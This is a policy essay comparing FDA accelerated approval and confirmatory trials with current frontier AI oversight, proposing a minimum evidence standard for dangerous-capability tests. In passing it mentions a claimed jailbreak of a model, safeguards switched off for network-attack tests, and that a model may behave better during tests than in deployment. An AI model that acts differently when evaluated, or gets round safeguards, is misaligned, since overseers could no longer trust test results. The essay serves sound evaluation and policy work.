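*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers 278 accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2021. Of these, 104 had unfinished trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original deadline. Four were between five and 12 years late. The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on drugs with late trials between 2018 and 2021.

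The best evidence on what the trials found comes from Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, reported in AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024). They followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, each for at least five years.

| Outcome | Number of uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent approval, with longer survival or better quality of life | 20 | 43% |
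| Permanent approval, with neither | 9 | 20% |
| Approval withdrawn | 10 | 22% |
| Trial still running | 7 | 15% |

The FDA gave permanent approval to nine of the 19 uses that had shown neither benefit. Some of these drugs may have slowed the cancer's growth, but that is itself a surrogate. This could be sensible policy if the FDA had promised an easier final standard before the trials. But if it lowered the standard after seeing the results, it taught companies that they may be able to keep selling a drug after a disappointing trial.

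Xu and colleagues calculate that the best withdrawal rate for borderline drugs is 23%, and infer from the actual rate of 22% that the FDA was close to the optimum. This comparison is weak because the actual rate depends on the FDA's willingness to withdraw drugs as well as on the quality of the drugs it approved.

*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* also found that drugs won full approval sooner when their confirmatory trials showed longer survival, after a median of 2.2 years compared with 3.7 years for the others. Companies may be slow to report weak results, though small effects also take longer to measure.

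Early access has still helped many patients. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 179,000 Medicare patients received cancer drugs this way for uses approved from 2012 to 2020, and gained about 76,000 years of life in total. Three of the 90 approvals produced 68% of that gain, and fewer than half of the patients took a drug that prolonged survival. The extra cost was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. The study compares early access with later access to the same drugs, so it leaves out any drug that companies would never have tested without early sales.

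AACR reports that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years over the period of the Liu study. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the FDA withdrew approval for one of the lung cancer drug's two uses after the confirmatory trial failed to show longer survival. But many of the studies that the FDA orders after approval, a wider group than confirmatory trials, are still behind schedule or overdue, according to FDA records examined in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026).

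### Aducanumab and the lower cutoff

In 2021 the FDA used accelerated approval for aducanumab (Aduhelm), Biogen's antibody against Alzheimer's disease, which had just missed the ordinary standard. Biogen had tested the drug in two large trials and stopped both in March 2019, after an independent committee reported that it was unlikely to help. House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats describe how Biogen then reanalyzed the data in discussion with the FDA and decided to apply after all. In the fuller data, Study 302 showed a benefit and Study 301 did not.

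For trials with 90% power and a 2.5% significance level, one pass and one failure together multiply the odds that a drug works by about 3.7. An Alzheimer's drug that started with a 0.1 probability of working would reach only 0.29. Stopping early makes the actual evidence harder to interpret.

In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether Study 302 could serve as the main evidence that aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, was effective. Ten voted no and one was uncertain. Dunn's *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease* (2021), a memo to the advisers from the head of the agency's neuroscience office, explains that the FDA turned to accelerated approval because the drug clearly reduced amyloid plaque (protein deposits in the brain), and the agency judged this reduction reasonably likely to help patients.

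According to Alzforum, a news site on Alzheimer's research, seven advisers later wrote that the evidence for plaque as a surrogate was lacking and that nobody had told them this route was an option. Endpoints News' *'Biased and misleading'* reported that the FDA's statisticians had also dissented. Aducanumab had removed plaque in both trials, including the one in which patients did no better.

Approving a drug with a 0.29 chance of working can be reasonable. By Lopomo and colleagues' figures for a cancer drug, that chance could justify sale to about half of patients. Plaque also had some promise as a surrogate, since lecanemab, another antibody that removes it, later slowed decline modestly and won full approval in 2023. The greater problem is that the FDA moved to the lower cutoff after the drug had failed to convince the agency's advisers under the higher one. If any company can get the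 same switch, the lower cutoff becomes the actual standard, and companies will measure a surrogate in every trial in case the main result falls short. The regulator could make them choose a route before the results arrive.

The terms were also loose, because the FDA could not yet require that the confirmatory trial be under way and did not limit sales to a share of patients. Medicare limited sales instead by paying only for patients who joined a study of whether the drug worked. MedPath's *Inspector General Questions FDA's Accelerated Approval for Biogen, Sarepta Drugs* reports that Biogen withdrew Aduhelm in January 2024 after a disappointing launch. The provisional approval therefore ended for commercial reasons before results from a confirmatory trial could end it.

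A congressional report found that the FDA had worked too closely with Biogen and failed to document many of their contacts (Alzforum summarizes it). HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* then examined 24 accelerated approvals and found problems in three, including Biogen's aducanumab, all of which the FDA had approved despite objections from its reviewers or advisers. The FDA rejected a recommendation to define when its internal council on accelerated approval must give advice, and the inspector general closed the matter in May 2026 with nothing changed.

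### When early approval can work

The value of conditional approval depends on what the regulator can learn after sales begin. The regulator can learn little from ordinary use, as with stents, and the patients who get a new drug may also be richer or healthier than those who don't. The regulator therefore needs a controlled trial that has already enrolled enough patients and measures an outcome that will appear within a few years.

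The company must also expect to lose its approval if the trial fails or never finishes. In the example, each year of delay is worth $100 million to a company whose drug doesn't work. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth and another of the inspector general's three cases, stayed on the market for about four years after its confirmatory trial failed. Even under the faster procedure, the FDA must invite public comments on a withdrawal and publish its responses, according to The FDA Group, a consultancy. A regulator could weaken the incentive to delay by reducing the permitted share of patients each year until the results arrive.

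Finally, withdrawal has to stop the harm. The regulator's payoff of 3.0 in the example assumes that a bad drug does damage for three years and then none. Suppose the product is an implant that surgeons can't safely remove, and that a bad one does the same damage each year for all 12 years. The regulator still gains 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 from the chance that the implant is good, but it loses 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 from the chance that it is bad. Its payoff falls to −2.4, so it should refuse early sale even if the company would respond by abandoning the final trial.

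## Who sets the tests and cutoffs for frontier AI today

No US or EU law requires developers to get approval before releasing a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems). Governments rely on voluntary programs and disclosure rules, most of which let the developer design the test, choose the cutoff and decide what to do about the result. The table shows these arrangements as of December 2026.

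| Rule | Who designs the test | Who sets the cutoff | Are they public? | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | Federal security agencies | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | No | The government asks for up to 30 days' access |
| White House Accord | Each company and the auditor it hires | Each company | Only a roadmap for safety controls | Nothing fixed |
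| California's SB 53 | The developer | The developer | Yes, in outline | Fines if the developer breaks its own rules |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | The developer | The developer | Yes, in outline | Much as in California |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The developer, within limits | The developer, within limits | Mostly only to the regulator | The developer should hold the model back, and the regulator can fine it or order a withdrawal |

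### The executive order and its secret framework

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, directs security agencies to build a classified set of tests of what AI models can do in cyberspace. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier draft called for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

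This is the only rule in the table under which the developer controls neither the test nor the cutoff. But crossing the cutoff doesn't count as failing, because the order sets no score at which the government would refuse release and rules out reading its terms as a licensing requirement. The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was good at designing pathogens but bad at hacking would fall outside it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the voluntary approach could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

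The order also called for a voluntary framework for how companies and the government would work together. Officials said in August that it was finished. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

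The White House's AI pre-release review framework was still secret at last report. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents on 1 September, and the government replied on 30 October that it would release none of the 30 records it had found. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the records include the framework, seven pages dated 31 July, which the government withheld partly on national security grounds. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal as of early November.

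Another 28 of the records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. The first is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework's date, so the government seems to have been making these decisions before it finished writing the rules for them.

It makes sense to keep the tests themselves secret, because published hacking tasks could help attackers, and a developer could train its model on them, much as Volkswagen built its cars around a known emissions test. These reasons apply less well to the framework, because the companies with the most to gain from gaming it have already seen it, while outsiders who might find mistakes have not. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that this arrangement favors large companies, and notes that the preview largely left out open-source developers.

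The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside can catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centers, which don't depend on AI companies for money, assess the models under the same secrecy rules. Government officials would still make the final decision. The outside assessment would add time to a review that lasts at most 30 days, but it would provide a technical check while keeping the tests secret.

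### Where developers write both the test and the threshold

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks and what thresholds they use. They must also publish a summary of their assessments when they release a new frontier model, and they must report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for setting a lenient threshold in it.

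The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount that a company with $500 million in annual revenue brings in every 18 hours or so. The law therefore depends mainly on publicity and on courts and customers reacting to what companies disclose.

In the baseline drug example, the applicant chose the test but the regulator still decided on approval, and the regulator's payoff was zero. If the applicant had also decided on approval, it would have approved all 1,000 drugs, and the regulator's payoff would have been 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 per application. AI developers have reasons to be more careful than this, since a disaster could ruin them, but the rules add little to those reasons.

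SB 53 makes more sense as a way to collect evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this approach on the grounds that companies have most of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and tries to verify their claims. The report accepts that California still needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models. Until it does, the state will take far more claims on trust than it verifies.

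New York and Illinois have followed California. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue limit as California's, requires companies to publish safety frameworks, and gives them only 72 hours to report a serious incident. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can check whether a company followed its framework, but the company still chooses the threshold unless the law also gives the auditor a standard to apply.

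The EU AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the largest general-purpose models to test them and reduce any "systemic" risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice that independent experts drew up in 2025. Under the code, a company defines its own risk levels and decides which are acceptable, but it has to cover four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It normally has to use outside evaluators as well, and it reports its results to the European Commission's AI Office.

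A company that signs the code also promises not to go ahead with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. The Commission can run its own evaluations, order a model off the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act gave the Commission these powers over general-purpose models from August 2026, so there is hardly any record yet of how strictly it will judge a company's own thresholds.

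### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that they promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) sums up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, saying that the companies were to press ahead and police themselves.

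The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the ones that the companies have now accepted:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
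- By the same date, it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The companies therefore have to hire their auditors at least a month before the standards are due. Each company also picks its own auditor, who has no deadline to finish. None of the dated commitments specifies a test of whether a model can do something dangerous (a capability test) or a result that would stop a release.

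Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the accord legal force. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. If the companies' internal standards became law unchanged, the companies would be bound by rules they wrote themselves.

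### The dispute over Claude Fable

In the summer of 2026, the government showed that it could take a model off the market without a licensing law. When Anthropic decided to widen access to two of its models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, the White House responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States. The Cato Institute, which opposed the controls, reports that Anthropic found the rule too complex to enforce and shut the models down for everyone. The Congressional Research Service instead describes the administration as "requiring Anthropic to suspend access" to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

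By Cato's account, Anthropic said it had tested Fable with government officials, who had assured the company that the model was safe. Another private organization then claimed to have found a jailbreak, a way around its safeguards. The government justified the controls with verbal evidence, and nobody reported an expert evaluation. The controls ended after weeks of private talks, and Fable came back with tighter safeguards that send users' requests to a weaker model more often. OpenAI also delayed ChatGPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request.

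The government may have been right, since a working jailbreak for a model that is good at hacking would justify acting quickly, and officials may have had classified evidence. Cato's stronger complaint is that outsiders don't know what made Fable too dangerous to sell or what made it safe enough a few weeks later. Other developers can't learn from the case which safeguards to test or how well they have to work.

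The FDA has to explain its reasons in writing before it withdraws from an agreed trial protocol. The White House could have done the same in a classified letter, with a short public summary. If Anthropic's account is correct, the case also gives companies less reason to take part in voluntary testing, because Anthropic cooperated and still lost its market for several weeks. Cato expects the opposite, that companies will submit to the tests for fear of retaliation. Either way, companies would be responding to what officials might do next, because they have no published standard to meet.

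### How well approval regulation fits AI

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) is the most careful study of whether the FDA's approach would work for AI. It defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a company to run tests before taking a step, such as releasing a product, and uses the results to decide whether to allow it. Carpenter also co-wrote the earlier study of FDA errors and company size.

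By this definition, a regulator needs both a required test and a veto that depends on the result. Executive Order 14409 gives the government a test but no veto, and no test was required when the government used a veto in the Fable case. The EU comes closest, because developers have to test and the Commission can order a withdrawal, but developers don't have to wait for the Commission's decision before releasing a model.

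Carpenter and Ezell argue that testing and the regulator's veto reinforce each other. A company tests more thoroughly when the regulator's standard is higher than its own. It also has a reason to behave well if it expects to submit more products later, as drug companies do. AI developers release new models even more often, so this part of the FDA's approach should also work for AI.

Other parts of drug approval fit AI badly, first because it is harder to decide what the product is. A drug is a particular molecule, so data from thousands of patients who took it are easy to combine. But a developer or customer can retrain an AI model, give it new tools or build it into a larger system, and each change can alter the risk. The regulator has to decide which changes create a new product and whether evidence about one version applies to another.

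A model can also be dangerous before its release because someone could steal and use it, whereas a failed drug usually goes unused. The regulator might therefore need to approve a model's training as well as its release.

The second difficulty is that nobody has a full list of possible harms. Drug regulators know medicines often damage the liver, and have standard ways to measure that damage. With AI, experts may be able to name a harm without being able to estimate its probability, or may fail to imagine it at all. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the tests regulators ran on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than in use.

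This objection is somewhat weaker than it was in 2024, at least for cyberattacks. *Trust but Verify* points out that models have since found and exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. A regulator can now define that harm and test for it. The objection remains strong for dangers that have never occurred.

Third, a bad drug injures the people who take it, but an AI model released in a country with weak rules can do damage everywhere, so a country that vetoes the model is only partly protected from it. Withdrawing a model may not work either, because a developer that has published its weights (the numbers needed to run it) can't get the copies back. Conditional approval would then fail for the same reason it fails for an implant that surgeons can't remove.

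Finally, the regulator has to find out what companies are doing. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nobody watches AI developers as closely. Even the FDA struggles with this. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs approved in 2008, which found that within five years companies had completed only 26 of the 85 studies they were required to do. AI regulators have one advantage, because training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data-center operators can probably detect it.

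Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approval regulation of AI may not exist yet, but could develop. They would have regulators learn from weaker rules first, as happened with drugs. The 1906 drug law let the government remove products from the market but gave it no veto over ordinary medicines, and the FDA's later powers depended on decades of progress in pharmacology and statistics. Reporting duties, incident records and more standardized tests could similarly prepare for approval regulation of AI. They acknowledge that a severe enough disaster could happen before the regulator has learned how to prevent it.

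### The argument over an "FDA for AI"

Supporters of approval want to move the burden of proof to the developer. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told Congress in 2023 that an FDA-like regulator should weigh the risks and benefits of AI systems before companies deploy them widely. In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, stressed that the need for approval also leads drug companies to produce evidence they would otherwise have little reason to collect, including evidence that their products work.

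A veto doesn't guarantee useful evidence. A regulator that decides case by case, using tests that developers design, may gain nothing from its power to reject. The FDA's veto works as well as it does because the agency also has rules about comparison groups, outcomes and statistical error. AI regulators have few such rules. This is a good reason to develop them before or along with a veto, but it hardly supports letting developers set both the test and the threshold.

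The Cato Institute makes the main case against requiring approval. It expects an AI regulator to fall under the influence of the companies it regulates, or to punish companies the government dislikes. It considers this risk especially high for a product that people use to express themselves. It also thinks FDA-style review is too heavy for a fast-moving technology.

But Cato concedes that a process created by Congress would improve on the current one by requiring the regulator to decide on technical grounds, publish its reasons and allow appeals. In the Fable case, the government restricted a model without any of these safeguards. Opponents of formal approval therefore can't assume that the alternative is no approval, because officials without a licensing law may use export controls instead. Cato proposes a law with clear limits that covers only significant risks, which is closer to what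 moderate supporters of approval want than one would expect from the slogans.

Others argue that self-regulation and lawsuits are enough. Carpenter and Ezell answer that approval doesn't have to replace either, since drug companies need FDA approval and can still be sued. Lawsuits also do little to deter a company from taking risks so large that it could never pay for the damage.

The objection that approval protects large companies is harder to answer. Testing costs weigh most on small developers, and a regulator may prefer a concentrated industry because a few large companies are easier to watch. The state laws reduce the burden on small developers by applying their main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a small company could build an equally capable model as training gets cheaper. A rule based on what the model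 can do would cover it.

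## Writing a minimum evidence standard for AI capability tests

An AI developer that tests its own model for dangerous capabilities benefits if the test is too weak to find any, just as a drug company benefits if its safety trial is too weak to find harm. A minimum evidence standard would set how much testing the developer must do before a clean result counts in its favor.

Take the claim that a model doesn't give dangerous help with task X, where X might be breaking into a well-defended company network. A draft standard for that claim could have seven rules:

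1. The developer claims that the model, with its safeguards off, succeeds at X in fewer than 5% of attempts.
2. The developer has to prove the claim, so too little evidence counts against it.
3. At least two teams, one of them independent, try to make the model succeed, with at least the budget of a plausible attacker.
4. The teams make at least 59 attempts, and the protocol fixes in advance how many successes the developer may have and still pass.
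5. The developer and the regulator agree the protocol before testing starts and reopen it only on listed grounds.
6. Part of the test is the same for every model, and the rest fits the particular model.
7. A new version needs a full test unless it does no better on the standard part than the last fully tested model.

### The success rate to rule out

No amount of testing can show that a model never succeeds, so the regulator has to name a success rate that it won't accept. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is

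(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A model that succeeds 5% of the time fails ten times in a row with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A developer that stopped at ten attempts would therefore usually miss the dangerous capability. The developer would need 59 attempts to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

| Success rate per attempt | Attempts without a success needed to rule it out | Attacker's chance with 10 attempts | Attacker's chance with 100 attempts |
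|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 89% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 59 | 40% | 99% |
| 1% | 299 | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1% | 10% |

A limit of 5% may be too loose, because attackers can also make repeated attempts. Showing that an attacker's overall chance of success is below 10% takes about 28 test attempts, all of them failures, for every attempt the attacker can make. The limit should therefore depend on the task. A thief can repeat a quick computer attack until it works, unless a failure alerts the victim, whereas each attempt in a laboratory may take weeks.

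The same arithmetic applies when a developer admits that its model can do X but claims that its safeguards stop people from using it that way. To show with 95% confidence that the safeguards fail less than 1% of the time, the developer needs 299 independent runs without a failure.

### Room for a few successes

Ten failures in a row rule out only success rates above 26%, so a developer that tested ten times would not meet the draft standard. But requiring zero successes in 59 attempts is harsh on a model well within the limit. The table shows how often models with different true success rates would pass.

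| Test | Model at 5% passes | Model at 1% passes | Model at 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 attempts, no successes | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 59 attempts, no successes | 5% | 55% | 94% |
| 93 attempts, at most one success | 5% | 76% | Over 99% |
| 181 attempts, at most four successes | 5% | 96% | Over 99% |

The dangerous model is equally likely to pass any of the last three tests, but the safer models are much more likely to pass the larger ones. A developer with a model at 1% therefore has a reason to run 181 attempts, just as companies with harmless diabetes drugs had a reason to run large heart trials.

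The developer has to choose the number of attempts and the number of successes allowed before the test starts. If the developer began with 59 attempts and no successes allowed, extended the test to 93 attempts after one success, and then to 124 after a second, a model that succeeds on 5% of attempts would pass the test about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

### Why runs are often not independent

These calculations assume that runs are independent. In practice, runs share the same model, instructions, software tools and simulated network, so one mistake can make all of them fail.

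Test results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out what a model can do through better instructions, tools, extra training and repeated attempts. Suppose there is an even chance that a team has found an approach that works. With a working approach, the model succeeds in 10% of attempts, and otherwise it never succeeds. The average success rate is 5%, but the team would see 59 failures in a row about half the time. Running 5,900 attempts would not help, because an approach that doesn't work would fail every time.

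More teams would help if they work separately. If each team has an even chance of finding a working approach, five teams are needed to bring the chance that they all miss it below 5%. Few regulators could require five, so the draft requires two and partly compensates with rules on effort. Testers should switch off the safeguards, give the model the tools an attacker would have, and increase the budget until doubling it again no longer improves the results.

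Repeating the same tasks also adds less evidence than it seems to. If testers run 30 attempts on each of ten tasks, and results on the same task have a correlation of 0.2, the 300 attempts are worth about 44 independent ones. If the model fails every attempt, testers can then rule out only success rates above about 7%, rather than above 1%. More attempts on those ten tasks can never bring the total above the equivalent of 50 independent attempts.

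The developer should pay for the independent team but not choose it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that AI safety claims still rest on tests run by developers or by firms they select. It proposes a federal clearinghouse, funded by industry fees, that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers.

### The British network test

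The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) illustrates that successes are strong evidence and failures are weak evidence. The institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. It let three OpenAI models attack the network without human help. The table's figures come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

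| Model | Successful attacks | Median time to succeed | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

If the runs were independent, 12 successes out of 12 would show with 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds at least 78% of the time under these conditions. Some of the conditions favored the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching the network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. Every run shared that error, so the 12 successes can't show how often the model would get in from outside.

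The network was also smaller than most companies' networks, and the models had no internet access. The institute considers the result a lower bound on the models' abilities. If the standard is whether the model can do X, this result is enough to reject the developer's claim, at least for an attacker who already has a foothold in the network.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are much harder to interpret. The institute said the model might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different instructions. Even 12 independent failures would be consistent with a success rate of up to 22%.

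The failures also soon stopped being reassuring. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra by September. If the institute had tested Sol on its release day, a clean result would have applied to OpenAI's best model for about two months. The institute had spent five months building the network and expected it to remain difficult for much longer.

Each attempt cost $168, so 59 attempts would cost about $9,900 and 299 would cost about $50,000. A frontier developer or a criminal gang could easily afford either amount.

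### A trial with 153 novices

Some dangerous tasks require people to do physical work, so the question is whether they do better with the model than without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience were given up to 39 four-hour sessions in a biology laboratory. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and leading AI models without their safety filters, while the other 76 could use only the internet.

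The main outcome was completing three tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial rules out a tripling of novices' success rate but not a doubling.

The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, which would have given 90% power. At the lower rate they observed, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. If AI made no difference, a trial with the same success rate would need about 1,240 people to have a 90% chance of ruling out a doubling.

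So if a developer had claimed that its model less than doubles a novice's chance of success, this trial would not have met the standard. A regulator that looked only for a statistically significant difference would have accepted the claim.

Other results suggest that AI gave some help. In the cell culture task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it. A standard calculation gives a confidence interval of about 0.97 to 1.6 for the ratio of these rates, so the trial does rule out a doubling of the success rate on this task. People with AI were also more likely to complete each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. An analysis designed after the trial combined all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

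A regulator could base its cutoff on a step that many people complete, because the test would then need far fewer participants. That step would be a surrogate endpoint, and as with other surrogates, improvement on it might not mean improvement in the final outcome. If a later step stops most novices, help with an early one may not matter.

The result also applies only to the kinds of people and models tested. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for it to analyse. Experts, or novices with better elicitation, might have gained more. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial can't show whether AI helps people obtain them. The models date from mid-2025 and are much less capable than those of December 2026.

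The trial's conduct is a better model for a standard than its size. Hong and colleagues registered the design before the trial began, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know who had used AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the two funders. Both advised on the design but had no authority over it.

### What developers commit to in advance

A reader can judge a clean result only if the developer explains how it ran the test. STREAM, a reporting standard proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, is a checklist for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It asks developers to report, among other things:

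- which results would show that the model has, or lacks, the dangerous capability
- the exact version tested, the safeguards in place and the elicitation methods
- the number of runs and the uncertainty in the results
- what would prove the developer's conclusion wrong, and whether it registered this beforehand
- how long it had to interpret the results before release

If publishing a detail would help attackers, the developer can instead give it to an independent body, which confirms in the report that it has checked the detail. The same approach would also work for a secret government test.

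STREAM covers several rules in the draft standard, but it requires only disclosure. A developer that honestly reported ten attempts with poor elicitation could satisfy it. The checklist has no item for statistical power, although a reader could estimate it from the number of runs. McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM because many developers reported too little about how they had run their tests and how the results had affected their decisions.

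Developers set thresholds in advance, but mostly describe them in words. Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. Anthropic's higher biology threshold covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons.

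Neither definition gives a success rate, a number of attempts or an elicitation budget, so it is unclear whether one success in 100 attempts would count as "can". The definitions therefore don't commit the developer to any particular chance of detecting a dangerous model, even if its internal test plans are more precise.

The wording also leaves a lot to judgement near the threshold. Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 fell below its higher biology threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the company's February 2026 policy puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on its overall assessment of risk. This may produce better decisions when the evidence is mixed, but it makes those decisions harder for outsiders to check.

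OpenAI's practice comes closer to the draft standard on the burden of proof. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said early test results were strong enough that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, and it then released the model as its first at that level. A developer that required proof of danger could have used the same uncertainty to classify the model lower.

The statistic also has to be chosen beforehand. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing company Irregular, reports some results as average success rates and others as the number of challenges solved at least once. Both are useful, but the second matters more for an attacker willing to keep trying, and the two can differ widely. A model that solves each of 22 challenges in 10% of attempts has an average success rate of 10%, but with ten attempts at each it would solve about 14 of them at least once.

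### Agreeing the protocol and reopening it

An agreement modelled on the FDA's special protocol assessments would hold both sides to the design. For an AI test, the grounds for reopening it could be:

- a new elicitation method substantially raises the success rate of a model that has already been through the test
- someone shows outside the test that the model, or a weaker one, can do X
- an error in the setup could have changed the result

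The agreement should also state what happens if a test is set up incorrectly. After the setup error in Zero Energy, for example, the institute decided that in the next version it would test attackers outside the network separately from those with a foothold inside it. A protocol could have required such a rerun from the start.

Some changes are harmless if the people making them don't know how they will affect the result. Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for one task after their trial had ended, but before they learned who had used AI. A developer that lowered a pass mark after seeing its model's score would deserve much less trust.

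An AI developer can rehearse the test, whereas a drug company would find it very hard to run a large final-stage trial in secret before agreeing the protocol. For $9,900, an AI developer could make 59 private attempts on any task it has seen, then change the model or the proposed protocol until it expects to pass. The regulator should therefore keep some tasks secret until testing begins and require a record of all earlier runs on similar tasks.

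The agreement can't take too long either. A 45-day review like the FDA's would use up much of the time between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. It would be better to agree on one protocol, with an expiry date, for a whole family of models and review only departures from it.

### A standard core and tests for new versions

The UK institute plans to try other developers' models on Zero Energy, which would make it a standard test. But two models have already solved it every time, so it can show whether a later model is better only by comparing time and cost.

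The core therefore needs tasks with a wide range of difficulty, and credit for partial progress. The AI Security Institute's earlier and easier network attack had 32 steps. The institute reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. If the average rises, a regulator can see that capability is growing before a model first completes the whole attack.

Difficulty labels based on human judgement may be a poor guide to how hard a challenge is for a model, so the regulator should check them against the results of several models. On Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the challenges labelled easy and 17% of those labelled hard. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% and 39%, and neither model solved any in the top category.

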